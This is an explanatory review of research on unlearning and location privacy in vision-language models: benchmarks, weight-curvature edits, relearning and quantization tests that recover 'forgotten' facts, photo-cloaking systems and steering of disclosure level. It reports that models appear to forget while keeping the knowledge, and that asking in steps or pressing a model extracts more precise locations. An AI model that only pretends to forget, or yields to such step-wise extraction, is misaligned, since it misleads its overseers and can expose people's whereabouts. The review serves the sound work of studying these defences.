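A model that no longer answers direct questions about a person may still identify them by combining clues. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* tests for this with IDUnlearn-Bench, a benchmark of 60 invented people with photos, documents and relationships. Of the available tests, this is the closest to working out a place from several regional cues. The researchers taught the profiles to six models, then made each model forget five of the people.

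Direct questions ask for a fact about a named or pictured person. Reconstruction questions combine clues, for instance a relationship and a personal detail, and ask who fits both. This table shows what happened with MMUnlearner when it could change only the language model:

| Model | Facts about people to forget | Reconstruction of people to forget | Facts about people to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
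| Qwen3-VL-4B, never taught | 10.5% | 24.4% | 9.5% |
| Taught | 98.6% | 71.1% | 100.0% |
| After unlearning | 44.8% | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, never taught | 8.1% | 28.9% | 7.7% |
| Taught | 98.6% | 71.1% | 100.0% |
| After unlearning | 14.3% | 33.3% | 64.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, never taught | 13.3% | 62.2% | 10.0% |
| Taught | 98.6% | 75.6% | 99.7% |
| After unlearning | 42.4% | 13.3% | 94.5% |

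The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost more than half of the facts but was still just as good at reconstruction, with two more correct answers out of 45 than before. The larger Qwen model scored almost as low on reconstruction as a model that had never learned the profiles, but it also lost over a third of the facts about people it was supposed to remember.

LLaVA seems to be an exception, but its results suggest that the unlearned model was avoiding answers rather than lacking the knowledge. It scored 13.3% on reconstruction and retained most of the facts it was meant to keep. A LLaVA model that was never taught the profiles scored 62.2% on the same questions, presumably because many of the answers are easy to guess.

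A relationship also connects two people, and the model may have been meant to retain information about one of them. Information about a friend can therefore lead back to the forgotten person. Similarly, if a developer removed only knowledge about the bollard in a street photo, the road lines could lead back to what was forgotten.

How much the models forgot also depended on the direction of the question. Among facts that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had known in both directions, after unlearning it could still give the fact for a person 40% of the time, but it could name the person from the fact every time. With LLaVA, only questions from person to fact still worked. A bollard test should therefore ask both where a bollard is used and which bollards a country uses.

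The share of facts recovered also depended on the starting clue. With the smallest Qwen model, a person's name recovered 25% of the facts the model had known, a fingerprint 41% and a face 55%. Together the three clues recovered 71%, so testing only one would have missed many of these facts.

Shared facts were harder to remove than unique ones. The models could still give a person's nationality in 83% of cases, but an ID number in only 31%. Nationality is easier to guess, but the researchers also point out that training on the people the model should still know reinforces any answer they share with a forgotten person. Regional cues have the same problem. If a developer removes a bollard's link to Austria but keeps its link to Slovenia, training on the Slovenian photos may restore some of what the model lost.

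### How faces and styles differ from regional cues

For a face, the most similar knowledge to protect is usually other faces, but for a bollard it includes what the bollard itself looks like. Lin and colleagues didn't test whether forgetting also removes knowledge of appearance, for example by asking a model that had forgotten Ferguson's name to describe his hair or glasses.

A visual style also differs in that it affects the whole picture, whereas a bollard takes up only a few patches of the image. Separating photos by which bollard they contain would probably be harder than separating sketches from photos. The method might also separate them by the rest of the scenery, and then it would remove knowledge of much more than the bollard.

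The models also learned this knowledge differently from how they learn regional cues. IDUnlearn-Bench taught its invented profiles by training only the language model, with the vision encoder frozen. A model picks up regional cues during its original training, when both parts may learn them. Celebrity faces are a better match because models also learn them during original training, but they appear alongside names in a great many captions. Few captions mention a bollard, so the link between a bollard and its region may be weaker and easier to remove. Kawamura and colleagues' difficulty with photos fits this idea but is only indirect evidence.

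It is also harder to tell whether forgetting has worked with regional cues. A portrait of Ferguson usually contains little besides his face that identifies him, so a model that still names him has probably kept the association. But a model that still answers Austria may have lost the bollard fact and be relying on other cues.

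## Does removing facts from language models leave reasoning intact?

Researchers can distinguish lost knowledge from worse reasoning more easily in text than in street photos, because they can ask a model the same question with and without the relevant facts in the prompt. A model that fails only when the prompt omits the facts has lost access to them but can still reason with them.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, made this kind of comparison in a language model. They deleted the parts of its weights that few inputs rely on, without choosing any facts to remove, and then checked which abilities the model had lost.

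### Deleting what few inputs use

The method relies on loss curvature, which is how steeply a model's loss rises when its weights move in a particular direction. Moving the weights along a direction that supports something used in nearly all text, such as grammar, raises the loss almost everywhere, so the direction's average curvature is high. Moving them along a direction that supports only one memorised passage raises the loss on that passage and little else, so its curvature averaged over millions of words is close to zero.

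An exact measurement would need a table with an entry for every pair of weights. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that is about 280 trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation known as K-FAC, which needs only about 34 million. For each weight matrix W, they:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. Record each vector a that enters W, and the gradient g, which shows how W's output affects the loss.
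2. Average these into two tables, A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ.
3. Find the main directions in each table. A has directions v_j with strengths μ_j, and G has directions u_i with strengths λ_i.
4. Rewrite W as a sum of components, one for each pair of directions. Each component has a size, C_ij = u_iᵀWv_j, and an estimated curvature, λ_i × μ_j.
5. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and delete the rest.

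The edited matrix is:

W_edited = sum over kept pairs of C_ij u_i v_jᵀ

They edited three of the 32 layers in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. These are some of its scores:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| School maths problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
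| Trivia with the relevant Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Logic puzzles with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |

In the main comparison, the edited model kept 95–106% of its original score on logic, 93–99% on questions with a source in the prompt, 74–86% on facts from memory, 66–74% on maths and 3–16% on recitation. On trivia, the closest comparison to an open-book test, its score fell 13 points when it answered from memory but only 4 when it had the Wikipedia page, so most of what it lost was recall.

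This is good evidence that recall and logical reasoning rely on partly different weights. However, the edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and it doesn't target particular facts. Accuracy hardly changed on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by as much as 78% on rarer ones, such as the name of a company's chief executive. The link between a black-capped bollard and Austria is probably rare in text too, but removing it this way would also remove many other rare facts.

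*CrispEdit* (2026) uses the same approximation to make chosen edits. It confines them to low-curvature directions, where edits should disturb general abilities least. If rare facts mostly depend on those directions, targeted removal could work there too.

Merullo and colleagues also tried their method on an image classifier that they had trained with random labels on 10% of the images. The classifier could learn these labels only by memorising them. The edit reduced the share of these images for which it gave the memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share for which it gave the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

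So a vision model can lose memorised associations and still recognise what is in a picture. But each random label applied to only one image, while the link between the bollard and Austria helps with every photo that contains the bollard. In that respect the link resembles the general patterns that the edit preserves, so the edit might not have removed it.

### Why did arithmetic suffer?

The edit did not cleanly separate knowledge from reasoning, because it harmed the model's maths more than its knowledge of facts. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added these up to 220 instead of 260. Its score on multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, and its score on counting objects in a list fell from 62.4% to 39.6%. Its score on computer science questions stayed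 at 26%.

Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations for why the edit harmed arithmetic. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, in which case part of its arithmetic is stored knowledge. Or exact calculation may need specialised weights that few other tasks use, in which case the edit damaged a real reasoning skill because that skill depends on the same kind of weights as rare facts. Arithmetic problems activated the low-curvature components unusually strongly, but this would be true under either explanation.

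The edit therefore separates widely used weights from narrowly used ones, which only partly matches the division between reasoning and knowledge. In geolocation, some ways of combining cues seem less vulnerable to the edit than others. Ruling out Portugal because the signposts are the wrong shape resembles the logic puzzles that the model could still solve. But judging that a scene is twice as likely to be in Austria as in Slovenia might depend on finely tuned weights that few other tasks use. If so, an edit could damage that judgement even if the model still solved logic puzzles perfectly.

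### Forgetting in models that reason in writing

Text-only models can also leak forgotten facts in their written reasoning. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) removed hazardous knowledge from two reasoning models using RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activity on the forget set. This reduced correct answers to near the level of guessing, but 20% of the smaller model's written reasoning and 31% of the larger model's still leaked relevant information.

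The paper's own method, R²MU, adds two losses to RMU. The first scrambles the model's activity on both the forgotten subject and reasoning about it. The second keeps the model's activity on worked maths solutions close to its original values. In this table, "reasoning" is the average score on two maths tests and one science test, and the version "without protection" leaves out the second loss.

| Model | Reasoning that leaks | Correct answers on forgotten subject | Reasoning | General knowledge |
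|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before unlearning | 72.5% | 61.8% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| R²MU without protection | 1.0% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| R²MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| 14B, before unlearning | 86.5% | 75.7% | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 48.9% | 68.2% |
| R²MU without protection | 0.8% | 31.0% | 16.9% | 68.2% |
| R²MU | 0.0% | 30.7% | 63.0% | 68.4% |

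Without protection, the 8B model scored zero on all three reasoning tests. The science test is multiple choice, and random guesses would have scored about 25%, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers, which is a different failure from reasoning badly. Its general knowledge score hardly differed from RMU's.

With protection, the reasoning scores recovered almost completely, and the method still removed as much factual knowledge as it did without protection. This suggests that the way the method scrambled the model's activity damaged its reasoning, and that removing the facts did not itself require losing the reasoning.

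However, the leakage scores may be misleading. An AI judge decided whether each piece of reasoning leaked, and it counted irrelevant content as a success, so gibberish would pass.

In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) taught the same 8B model about invented authors and then used R²MU to make it forget some of them. On at least 95% of questions about the forgotten authors, the model's reasoning became broken or repetitive, and it often did not reach an answer. Its score on questions about other authors and general facts fell from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585. R²MU may have needed different settings for this task, since its developers acknowledge that the extra losses make it harder to tune.

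The two sets of results are compatible. R²MU may protect reasoning about maths, for which it uses worked examples, while destroying reasoning about the forgotten subject. That would be a serious failure if the forgotten subject were regional cues, because almost any street photo contains one.

REDaCT, Maccoby and Wang's own method, avoids the collapse by leaving the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier checks each sentence of the model's reasoning. When a sentence reveals a fact marked for removal, the system interrupts the reasoning, inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards a refusal, and lets it continue. With REDaCT, the model refused every direct question about the authors marked for removal, and its score on other material stayed within 0.016 of the original. Like R-MUSE, REDaCT suppresses the knowledge without removing it.

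For geolocation, the inserted vector would have to steer the model back to the other evidence in the photo instead of towards a refusal.

### Reaching the fact by another route

A model that reasons well can sometimes deduce a fact that was removed from it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with invented families, where some relationships follow from others. For example, a model can deduce who someone's grandmother is if it retains who their mother is and who their mother's mother is. None of the methods tested could remove even one fact so that the model couldn't deduce it from the remaining facts, while keeping the model useful.

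Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, turned this into a broader benchmark with six types of multi-step question. One of their examples involves the fact that a man named Louis Joseph was a French citizen. Instead of asking for his nationality, they ask on which continent he held citizenship. They measure forgetting as:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

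A score of 100% means that the model no longer gets any of the questions right, and 0% means that its accuracy hasn't changed. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Direct question | Chain of facts | Elimination | Working backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| RMU | 22.0% | 33.0% | 81.3% | 10.6% |

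Elimination questions rule out some options and leave the model to infer the remaining one. Gradient ascent and NPO did poorly on these in all three models tested. For Qwen3-14B, NPO's forget quality was 4.7% on elimination questions, compared with 28.4% on direct questions.

Radu Casapu also used elimination to settle on Galicia, so this result is worrying for regional cues. A model might fail to answer "Which countries use this post?" but still give the right answer when told that the post isn't German, Czech or Polish. However, ruling out options also makes guessing easier, and forget quality doesn't correct for guessing, so some of the apparent leakage may be lucky guesses. RMU's results for Llama were the opposite, so elimination isn't always the weak point.

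Qian and colleagues also measured reasoning with Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult puzzles. In Llama, the PALU method resisted attempts to recover the forgotten facts far better than most other methods, but it halved the model's score on these puzzles. Another method, RMU, kept 99% of the score but left most of the target knowledge accessible. No method did well on all three of forgetting, resistance to recovery and reasoning.

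This is weaker evidence against separability than it looks, because Big-Bench Hard includes arithmetic, which was unusually fragile in Merullo and colleagues' experiment. The average may have fallen because the model got worse at arithmetic, at logic, or at both, and we can't tell which from the overall score.

Preserving a model's reasoning also partly conflicts with making removed facts unrecoverable, because a model that reasons better can use what it still knows to infer more of them. For example, a model made to forget Austria's bollard design should not be able to work it out from remaining facts about neighbouring countries.

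### Can a model use a forgotten fact when the prompt supplies it?

In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) ran the open-book test on unlearned models. They made two models forget some of TOFU's invented authors, then asked the models about those authors with and without a text containing the answer. A model that had lost only the facts should fail without the text and succeed with it.

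Most unlearned models did worse. When told that an author called Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi and asked where she grew up, a model unlearned with NPO answered Tokyo. After RMU, the model produced strings of meaningless syllables.

Peng and colleagues' remedy is another loss:

F_context = average over forgotten questions of KL(p(·|q, c) ‖ p_orig(·|q, c))

Here q is the question and c is the text containing the answer. KL measures how far the unlearned model's probabilities are from the original model's. Minimising it trains the model to answer as it did before when c is present, while the ordinary forget loss still applies when c is absent.

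An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 1:

| Model and method | From memory | With the text | From memory, new loss | With the text, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2B, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
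| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

With RMU, the new loss took the model from being unable to use the facts at all to using them almost perfectly, though it still couldn't recall them from memory. General scores fell by two or three points. With NPO, the model also recalled slightly more from memory, perhaps because training with the text retaught some of the facts.

This supports separability, but most of the questions could be answered by reading alone, since the answer was usually in the text almost word for word. The model had also trained on the same pairs of questions and texts that appeared in the main test. Performance dropped when the researchers put the answer in longer passages or added conflicting claims, though the new loss still helped a great deal. In one example, the model correctly assembled an author's full name from separate clues.

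The equivalent test for bollards would put a photo and a guidebook entry in the prompt. The model would have to recognise that the entry describes the post in the photo and combine the entry with the other cues. This is harder than finding Karachi in a paragraph, and it tests visual recognition as well as reasoning.

### Is the fact really gone?

Unlearning must remove the facts from the model's weights for intact reasoning to be good evidence that knowledge can be separated from reasoning. If the model has only stopped stating the facts, it may still reason well because little inside it has changed.

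An early attempt to check this came from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. Their relearning test works as follows:

1. Choose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. Make the model forget all of them.
3. Retrain it on 80% of them.
4. Test it on the other 20%, which it has not seen again.

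Retraining on one event can't teach the model the date of another. If the untrained 20% come back anyway, they must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger measure this with:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

They tested RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. In one test, it stayed high even after they had unlearned so aggressively that the model did badly on everything else. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing alone would have produced a recovery rate well above zero, but far below 88%.

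The results were different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model shortly before. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was under 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, which is roughly what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that recently taught facts are stored less deeply and are easier to remove. This was a single dataset, but it casts doubt on every benchmark that uses invented people, including TOFU. Models learn regional cues in their original training, so these cues are probably harder to remove than those benchmarks suggest.

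The test can also miss knowledge that is still there. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. A high recovery rate therefore proves that the method only suppressed the facts, but they may still be in the model when the rate is low.

Bollards suit this test well because knowing which design one country uses is little help in predicting which design a distant country uses. Vegetation is a poor fit, since a model retrained on where eucalyptus grows could infer something about other plants that grow in the same climate.

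More recent methods have not solved the problem. Qian and colleagues recovered facts without retraining by rounding the model's weights to lower precision, which people often do to run large models on cheap hardware. In Llama, this brought back 82% of the facts that NPO had seemed to remove and 86% of those that gradient ascent had seemed to remove. Rounding probably erased the changes that unlearning had made to the weights because they were smaller than a rounding step.

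### Models that never learned the facts

Leaving the facts out of the training data avoids the question of whether they are still in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text about dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the main training data by dropping every document that contained at least two terms from a list.

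The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. They matched the unfiltered model on tests of other knowledge, common sense and text comprehension. They also resisted relearning the missing material through 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of it, more than ten times what the comparison safeguards could withstand. One of those safeguards, which scrambles activity much as RMU does, failed quickly even during training on ordinary Wikipedia text.

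O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models an open-book test of 1,000 questions, each with a research abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, which shows that a model can use a fact it doesn't already know when the fact is in front of it. The models with scrambled activity did badly, as Peng and colleagues' RMU models did before the extra loss. These models had also lost some of their ability to use facts they were given.

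This is the best evidence that general abilities don't depend on a particular body of facts. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because few problems in the general tests required many steps. It also doesn't show whether facts can be removed from a model that has already learned them. Such a model may have come to use the same weights for those facts and for other purposes, which can't happen in a filtered model because it never learns the facts. Merullo and colleagues' edit is more relevant to existing models. It suggests that facts can be partly separated from reasoning, though they say that the knowledge they removed would probably resurface with further training.

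Filtering training data would be much harder for regional cues than for biology. Dangerous biology has its own vocabulary, so a list of terms helps to find it, but few captions mention regional cues such as bollards. A developer would have to remove Austrian place names from captions instead, and the model would probably also lose much of its ability to recognise famous Austrian buildings and towns.

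## Would forgetting the cues stop the model from working out the location?

Removing a cue association would probably not stop the model from working out where most photos were taken. A model that no longer treats a black-capped bollard as evidence for Austria could still infer that the photo comes from Austria, because most photos contain several cues. A developer could therefore fully remove the association and barely affect the answer.

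### How much does one cue add?

Suppose a model has to choose between Austria and Germany and considers them equally likely before it looks at the photo. The strength of each cue is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = how often the cue appears in photos from Austria / how often it appears in photos from Germany

If the cues are independent within each country, the model can multiply their ratios:

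odds of Austria = starting odds × ratio of cue 1 × ratio of cue 2 × ...

Let the bollard have a ratio of 20, the road line 4 and the vegetation 3. These numbers are invented, but they show how the cues add up:

| Cues the model can use | Odds of Austria | Probability of Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Bollard, road line and vegetation | 240 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Road line and vegetation | 12 to 1 | 92.3% |
| Vegetation | 3 to 1 | 75.0% |
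| None | 1 to 1 | 50.0% |

After forgetting the strongest cue, the model still answers Austria, so testing it on this photo alone would show no change in its answer. Over many photos like this one, its error rate would rise from 1 in 241 to 1 in 13. That is a large increase, but someone using the model to find a stranger's home would still get the right country 12 times out of 13.

To prevent the inference, a developer would have to bring every ratio close to 1, which could mean removing thousands of associations.

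Real cues are rarely independent. Bollards and road lines both follow national road standards, so the model learns little from the lines once it has seen the bollard. Suppose the lines have a ratio of 4 on their own but only 1.2 after the bollard. With all three cues, the odds are then 72 to 1, or a probability of 98.6%. Without the bollard, the lines' ratio is 4 and the odds are 12 to 1, as before. Forgetting the bollard now lowers the probability by about six percentage points instead of seven. If two cues always appeared together, forgetting one would not lower it at all.

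Other cues matter more in combination. German text on a shop suggests Austria, Germany or Switzerland, and the bollard suggests Austria or the former Yugoslavia, so together they leave only Austria. If the model forgets where the bollard is used, it can't choose among the three countries from the text alone. Forgetting is therefore most likely to change the answer when a single cue separates countries that otherwise look alike.

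### What happens when researchers erase a cue from the photo?

Systems that edit photos to protect privacy give indirect evidence of how much a model's answer depends on one cue. If the model still finds the right country after a cue is edited out of the photo, it would probably also do so after forgetting what the cue means.

Two research groups each built such a system and named it GeoCloak. In Xu and colleagues' GeoCloak, OpenAI's o3 lists the cues in a photo and the system picks one, favouring cues that are small and informative. An image editor then makes one version of the photo with the cue removed, one with it replaced, and one with a misleading cue added. The system keeps whichever version moves o3's guess furthest.

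They tested each type of edit on 172 photos like those people post on social media. These are the percentages that o3 placed correctly:

| Edit | Country | State | City | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 72.4 | 28.6 | 13.4 |
| White patch over the cue | 95.5 | 67.0 | 25.4 | 9.8 |
| Cue removed | 95.6 | 68.5 | 22.1 | 11.9 |
| Cue replaced | 75.9 | 46.6 | 15.4 | 9.3 |
| Misleading cue added | 71.4 | 42.7 | 13.2 | 4.9 |
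| Version that moved o3's guess furthest | 72.2 | 39.6 | 9.4 | 3.1 |

Removing the cue lowered country accuracy by only two points, but adding a false one lowered it by 26. In one example, o3 placed a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, partly because of a Tiffany & Co. shopfront. o3 gave the same answer after the editor removed the shopfront, but a fake plaque naming the Cuban writer José Martí moved its guess to Florida.

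Likelihood ratios explain the difference. Removing the Austrian bollard lowers its ratio from 20 down to 1. Replacing it with a German one could lower the ratio to 1/20, which would reduce the odds of Austria to 0.6:1 and make Germany the better guess. A model that has properly forgotten the bollard should treat it as no evidence, so the relevant row is the one for removed cues.

That row may understate the effect of forgetting. The system ranks cues 80% by how small they are and only 20% by o3's estimate of how informative they are, so the editor may often have removed a minor cue. The editor also removed only one cue from each photo, while unlearning could cover many. An edit can also change the photo in unintended ways, so Lee and colleagues, who erased vegetation and sky from photos of Los Angeles, interpret their results as sensitivity to the edit, not the causal importance of the cue.

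The full system also worked on models that were not involved in the editing. On the same kind of photos, it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's country accuracy from 98.9% to 65.7% and its city accuracy from 44.6% to 11.8%. GPT-5's city accuracy fell from 32.2% to 9.5%, but it still identified the right country for 83.4% of the photos.

### Why countries are harder to hide than cities

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built the other GeoCloak, which edits a photo in rounds. One AI agent lists the clues and guesses the location. A second agent chooses an edit, such as replacing text, erasing an object, adding a decoy or restyling a background building. It can also add faint noise designed to confuse models. The system undoes any edit that changes the main objects or alters the photo too much. It stops when the first agent names the wrong country, or after 20 rounds.

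The editing was tested on photos from 108 countries. Photos dominated by a famous landmark were left out because people who share them probably don't mind others knowing where they were. Average city accuracy fell from 41.2% to 9.9% across 11 combinations of models and methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used in the editing, was the most accurate model at naming the city. When it was asked directly where a photo was taken, its city accuracy fell from 51.3% to 13.8% and its country accuracy from 86.3% to 24.9%.

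The system usually needed two rounds to hide the city but five to hide the country. Erasing an object accounted for 37% of successful edits at the city level and 17% at the country level, where replacing text was the most common successful edit. Wu and colleagues suggest that a single street sign often reveals the city, while evidence of the country is spread across the scene.

One of their photos came from Rabat, Morocco. Replacing the car's Moroccan number plate with a French one moved the first agent's guess only to Casablanca, also in Morocco. Its guess moved to neighbouring Algeria only after the second agent had replaced a Moroccan-style sofa with a European one.

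*Hiding in Plain Sight* reports a similar pattern. Edits too faint to notice can hide the street or city where a photo was taken, but hiding the region or country often requires visible edits. Even with visible edits, models named the right country for 20% of photos.

Forgetting regional cues may not protect privacy. These cues mostly identify countries and regions, for which a photo tends to contain the most redundant evidence, so a model may still work out the country or region from what remains.

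### How editing a photo differs from editing a model

Editing a photo protects it from every model that might process it, including future ones, but Wu and colleagues' system took a median of 8.3 minutes and $0.32 per photo. Unlearning would protect everyone's photos, including those already online, but only against the model that had unlearned the cues, so a stalker could use another model.

Photo edits also can't show whether unlearning damages a model's ability to describe the bollard, because erasing the bollard leaves nothing to describe.

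The model might also weigh the other cues differently in the two cases. When an editor removes the bollard from the image, a model can rely more on the road lines, a shift Xu and colleagues call compensatory reweighting. A model that has forgotten what the bollard means still sees it, and might continue to discount the lines as if the bollard had already identified the country. In the example with correlated cues, the lines would keep their ratio of 1.2 and the odds would be 3.6 to 1, or 78%, instead of 92%. Further training might then restore the model's accuracy by teaching it to use the lines fully, without it relearning anything about bollards.

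### What else could the model use?

A model that had forgotten which bollards, road lines and plants belong to which region could often still work out a location from text in the photo. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) tested seven models on 120 photos of commercial and recreational areas, before and after hiding the text. All seven were less accurate without the text, especially at placing photos within 100 metres or 1 km.

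The importance of text depends on the photos. Text made a large difference on the street images in *From Pixels to Places*, but Li and colleagues found that city accuracy on a second set of photos was only 6 or 7 points lower without it. The text in those photos may have been less distinctive. Removing a model's ability to read isn't a practical way to stop it from using text to work out locations, since reading signs and menus is one of the most useful things these models do.

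General facts narrow the location too. If cars drive on the left, the photo isn't from Austria or Germany. Snow, palm trees and the angle of the sun limit the possible latitudes and seasons. A model needs these facts for other purposes, such as advising a tourist who plans to rent a car.

Web search can also replace the missing knowledge directly. The model could describe the post, search for "roadside post black cap reflector" and find a guidebook page that lists the countries. Photo edits work better against web search because they leave the model nothing to look up. Wu and colleagues tested their edits on systems including GeoVista, a small model trained to zoom into photos and search the web. The edits reduced its city accuracy from 35.2% to 11.1%.

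Even if a developer switches off search, users can paste a guidebook page into the prompt, and a model that can still reason should then answer Austria.

### Limiting what the model says

A developer can limit how precisely the model answers instead of removing its knowledge. Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this in *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*. They collected 1,000 conversations in which people asked GPT-4V where a photo was taken, and labelled how much each turn revealed, from the country down to the name of a building. They used this dataset, GPTGeoChat, to test whether a second model can detect when a conversation has revealed too much.

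For countries and cities, existing models could do this from instructions alone about as well as models trained for the task. Recognising finer details, such as a restaurant's name, seemed to require special training. This approach suits an organisation that can set one limit for all its users, but the right limit often depends on the photo.

Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for that problem in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* Contextual integrity is the idea that sharing information is acceptable when it follows the norms of the setting it came from. For example, naming the location of a famous landmark is usually fine, but doing so for a political protest could endanger the people in the photo.

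The benchmark has 1,200 photos, most showing people or other sensitive content. For each photo, annotators chose one of three levels of disclosure: reveal nothing useful, name the country or city, or give the exact place. In a test of 200 photos, two annotators mostly agreed, with a reliability score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

The model should withhold the location for about 40% of the photos, give only the country or city for 20%, and give the exact place for 40%. A fixed rule to name only the city would be right for only that 20%. These photos are more sensitive than average, so in ordinary use a strict rule would probably block harmless answers even more often.

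None of the 14 models matched the annotators on more than half of the photos when asked where a photo was taken. Here "in steps" means asking first for the country, then for the city and so on:

| Model | Too specific | Too vague | Too specific when asked in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 57.5% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 6.9% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 18.1% |

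Claude Sonnet 4 protected privacy best, largely because it was also unhelpful about photos where an exact answer was fine. Most models also gave more accurate locations when asked in steps. GPT-5 placed 48.6% of photos within 200 km when asked once and 63.6% when asked in steps, so it could evidently locate more photos than its first answers suggested.

Showing a model a few similar photos with the correct level helped. With three such examples, GPT-5 revealed too much 24.9% less often.

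### Steering the level of detail

Chen and colleagues used the same benchmark to test whether a model already has the information it needs to choose the right level. They took the model's internal vector just before it began to answer and trained a linear probe to predict the level the annotators chose. Across the models, the probe was right for 54% to 59% of photos, while the models' own answers were at the right level for only 28% to 47%. The signal is imperfect, but the models weren't making full use of it.

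They then used this signal to adjust the answer without changing any weights:

1. Run 717 example photos through the model and average the vectors for each level. Call the averages μ_A for silence, μ_B for country or city, and μ_C for the exact place.
2. Find the direction from μ_B to μ_A and the direction from μ_C to μ_B, scale both to length 1, and add them. The result, also scaled to length 1, is a, which runs from "give the exact place" to "reveal nothing".
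3. For a new photo, calculate the score u = (h − h̄) · a, where h is the photo's vector and h̄ is the average over all the examples. Two cut-offs turn the score into one of the three levels. This step is called routing.
4. While the model writes its answer, add a vector that makes answers vaguer if the level is silence, or one that makes them more specific if the level is the exact place. For the middle level, change nothing. This step is called steering.

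The steering vectors are computed from the model's activity during its earlier answers. For example, the vector for vaguer answers is the average activity during answers that revealed nothing, minus the average during answers that named a country or city.

These are the results on 243 photos kept aside for testing. The fine-tuned models learned the right level through additional training:

| Model | Right level, original | Right level, fine-tuned | Right level, steered | Too specific, original | Too specific, steered |
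|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9% | 51.4% | 54.1% | 23.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.3% | 64.2% | 58.5% | 43.6% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 38.7% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 40.7% | 28.0% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 33.0% | 48.6% | 54.1% | 26.2% | 18.8% |

Steering improved every model, and for three of the four it also reduced the share of answers that were too vague. So the improvement didn't come simply from making the models more cautious. But adding a written privacy policy to the prompt only raised or lowered accuracy by less than five points.

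Steering did little damage to other abilities. On three general tests of visual question answering, scores fell by less than three points in 11 of 12 comparisons. The largest drop was 4.3 points, for InstructBLIP on a test of college-level questions. Each test had only about 200 questions, so many of these differences could be noise.

The method is still weak as privacy protection, though. For photos where the models should not have revealed the location, the steered models gave at least the country 33% to 54% of the time, compared with 54% to 84% before steering. Choosing the wrong level of detail caused many of the mistakes, but not all. When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct level, the answers still matched it only 65% to 74% of the time.

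Steering also made Qwen2.5-VL-3B too specific more often when a user kept asking for more detail. This happened for 56.4% of photos with steering, compared with 30.9% without it. The pressure probably changed the score, so the router chose the exact place too often and the steering then pushed the model to give it. Including such prompts when building the router reduced the rate with steering to 33.3%, but the same change lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy on ordinary prompts from 54.1% to 40.5%.

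### Which approach protects people better?

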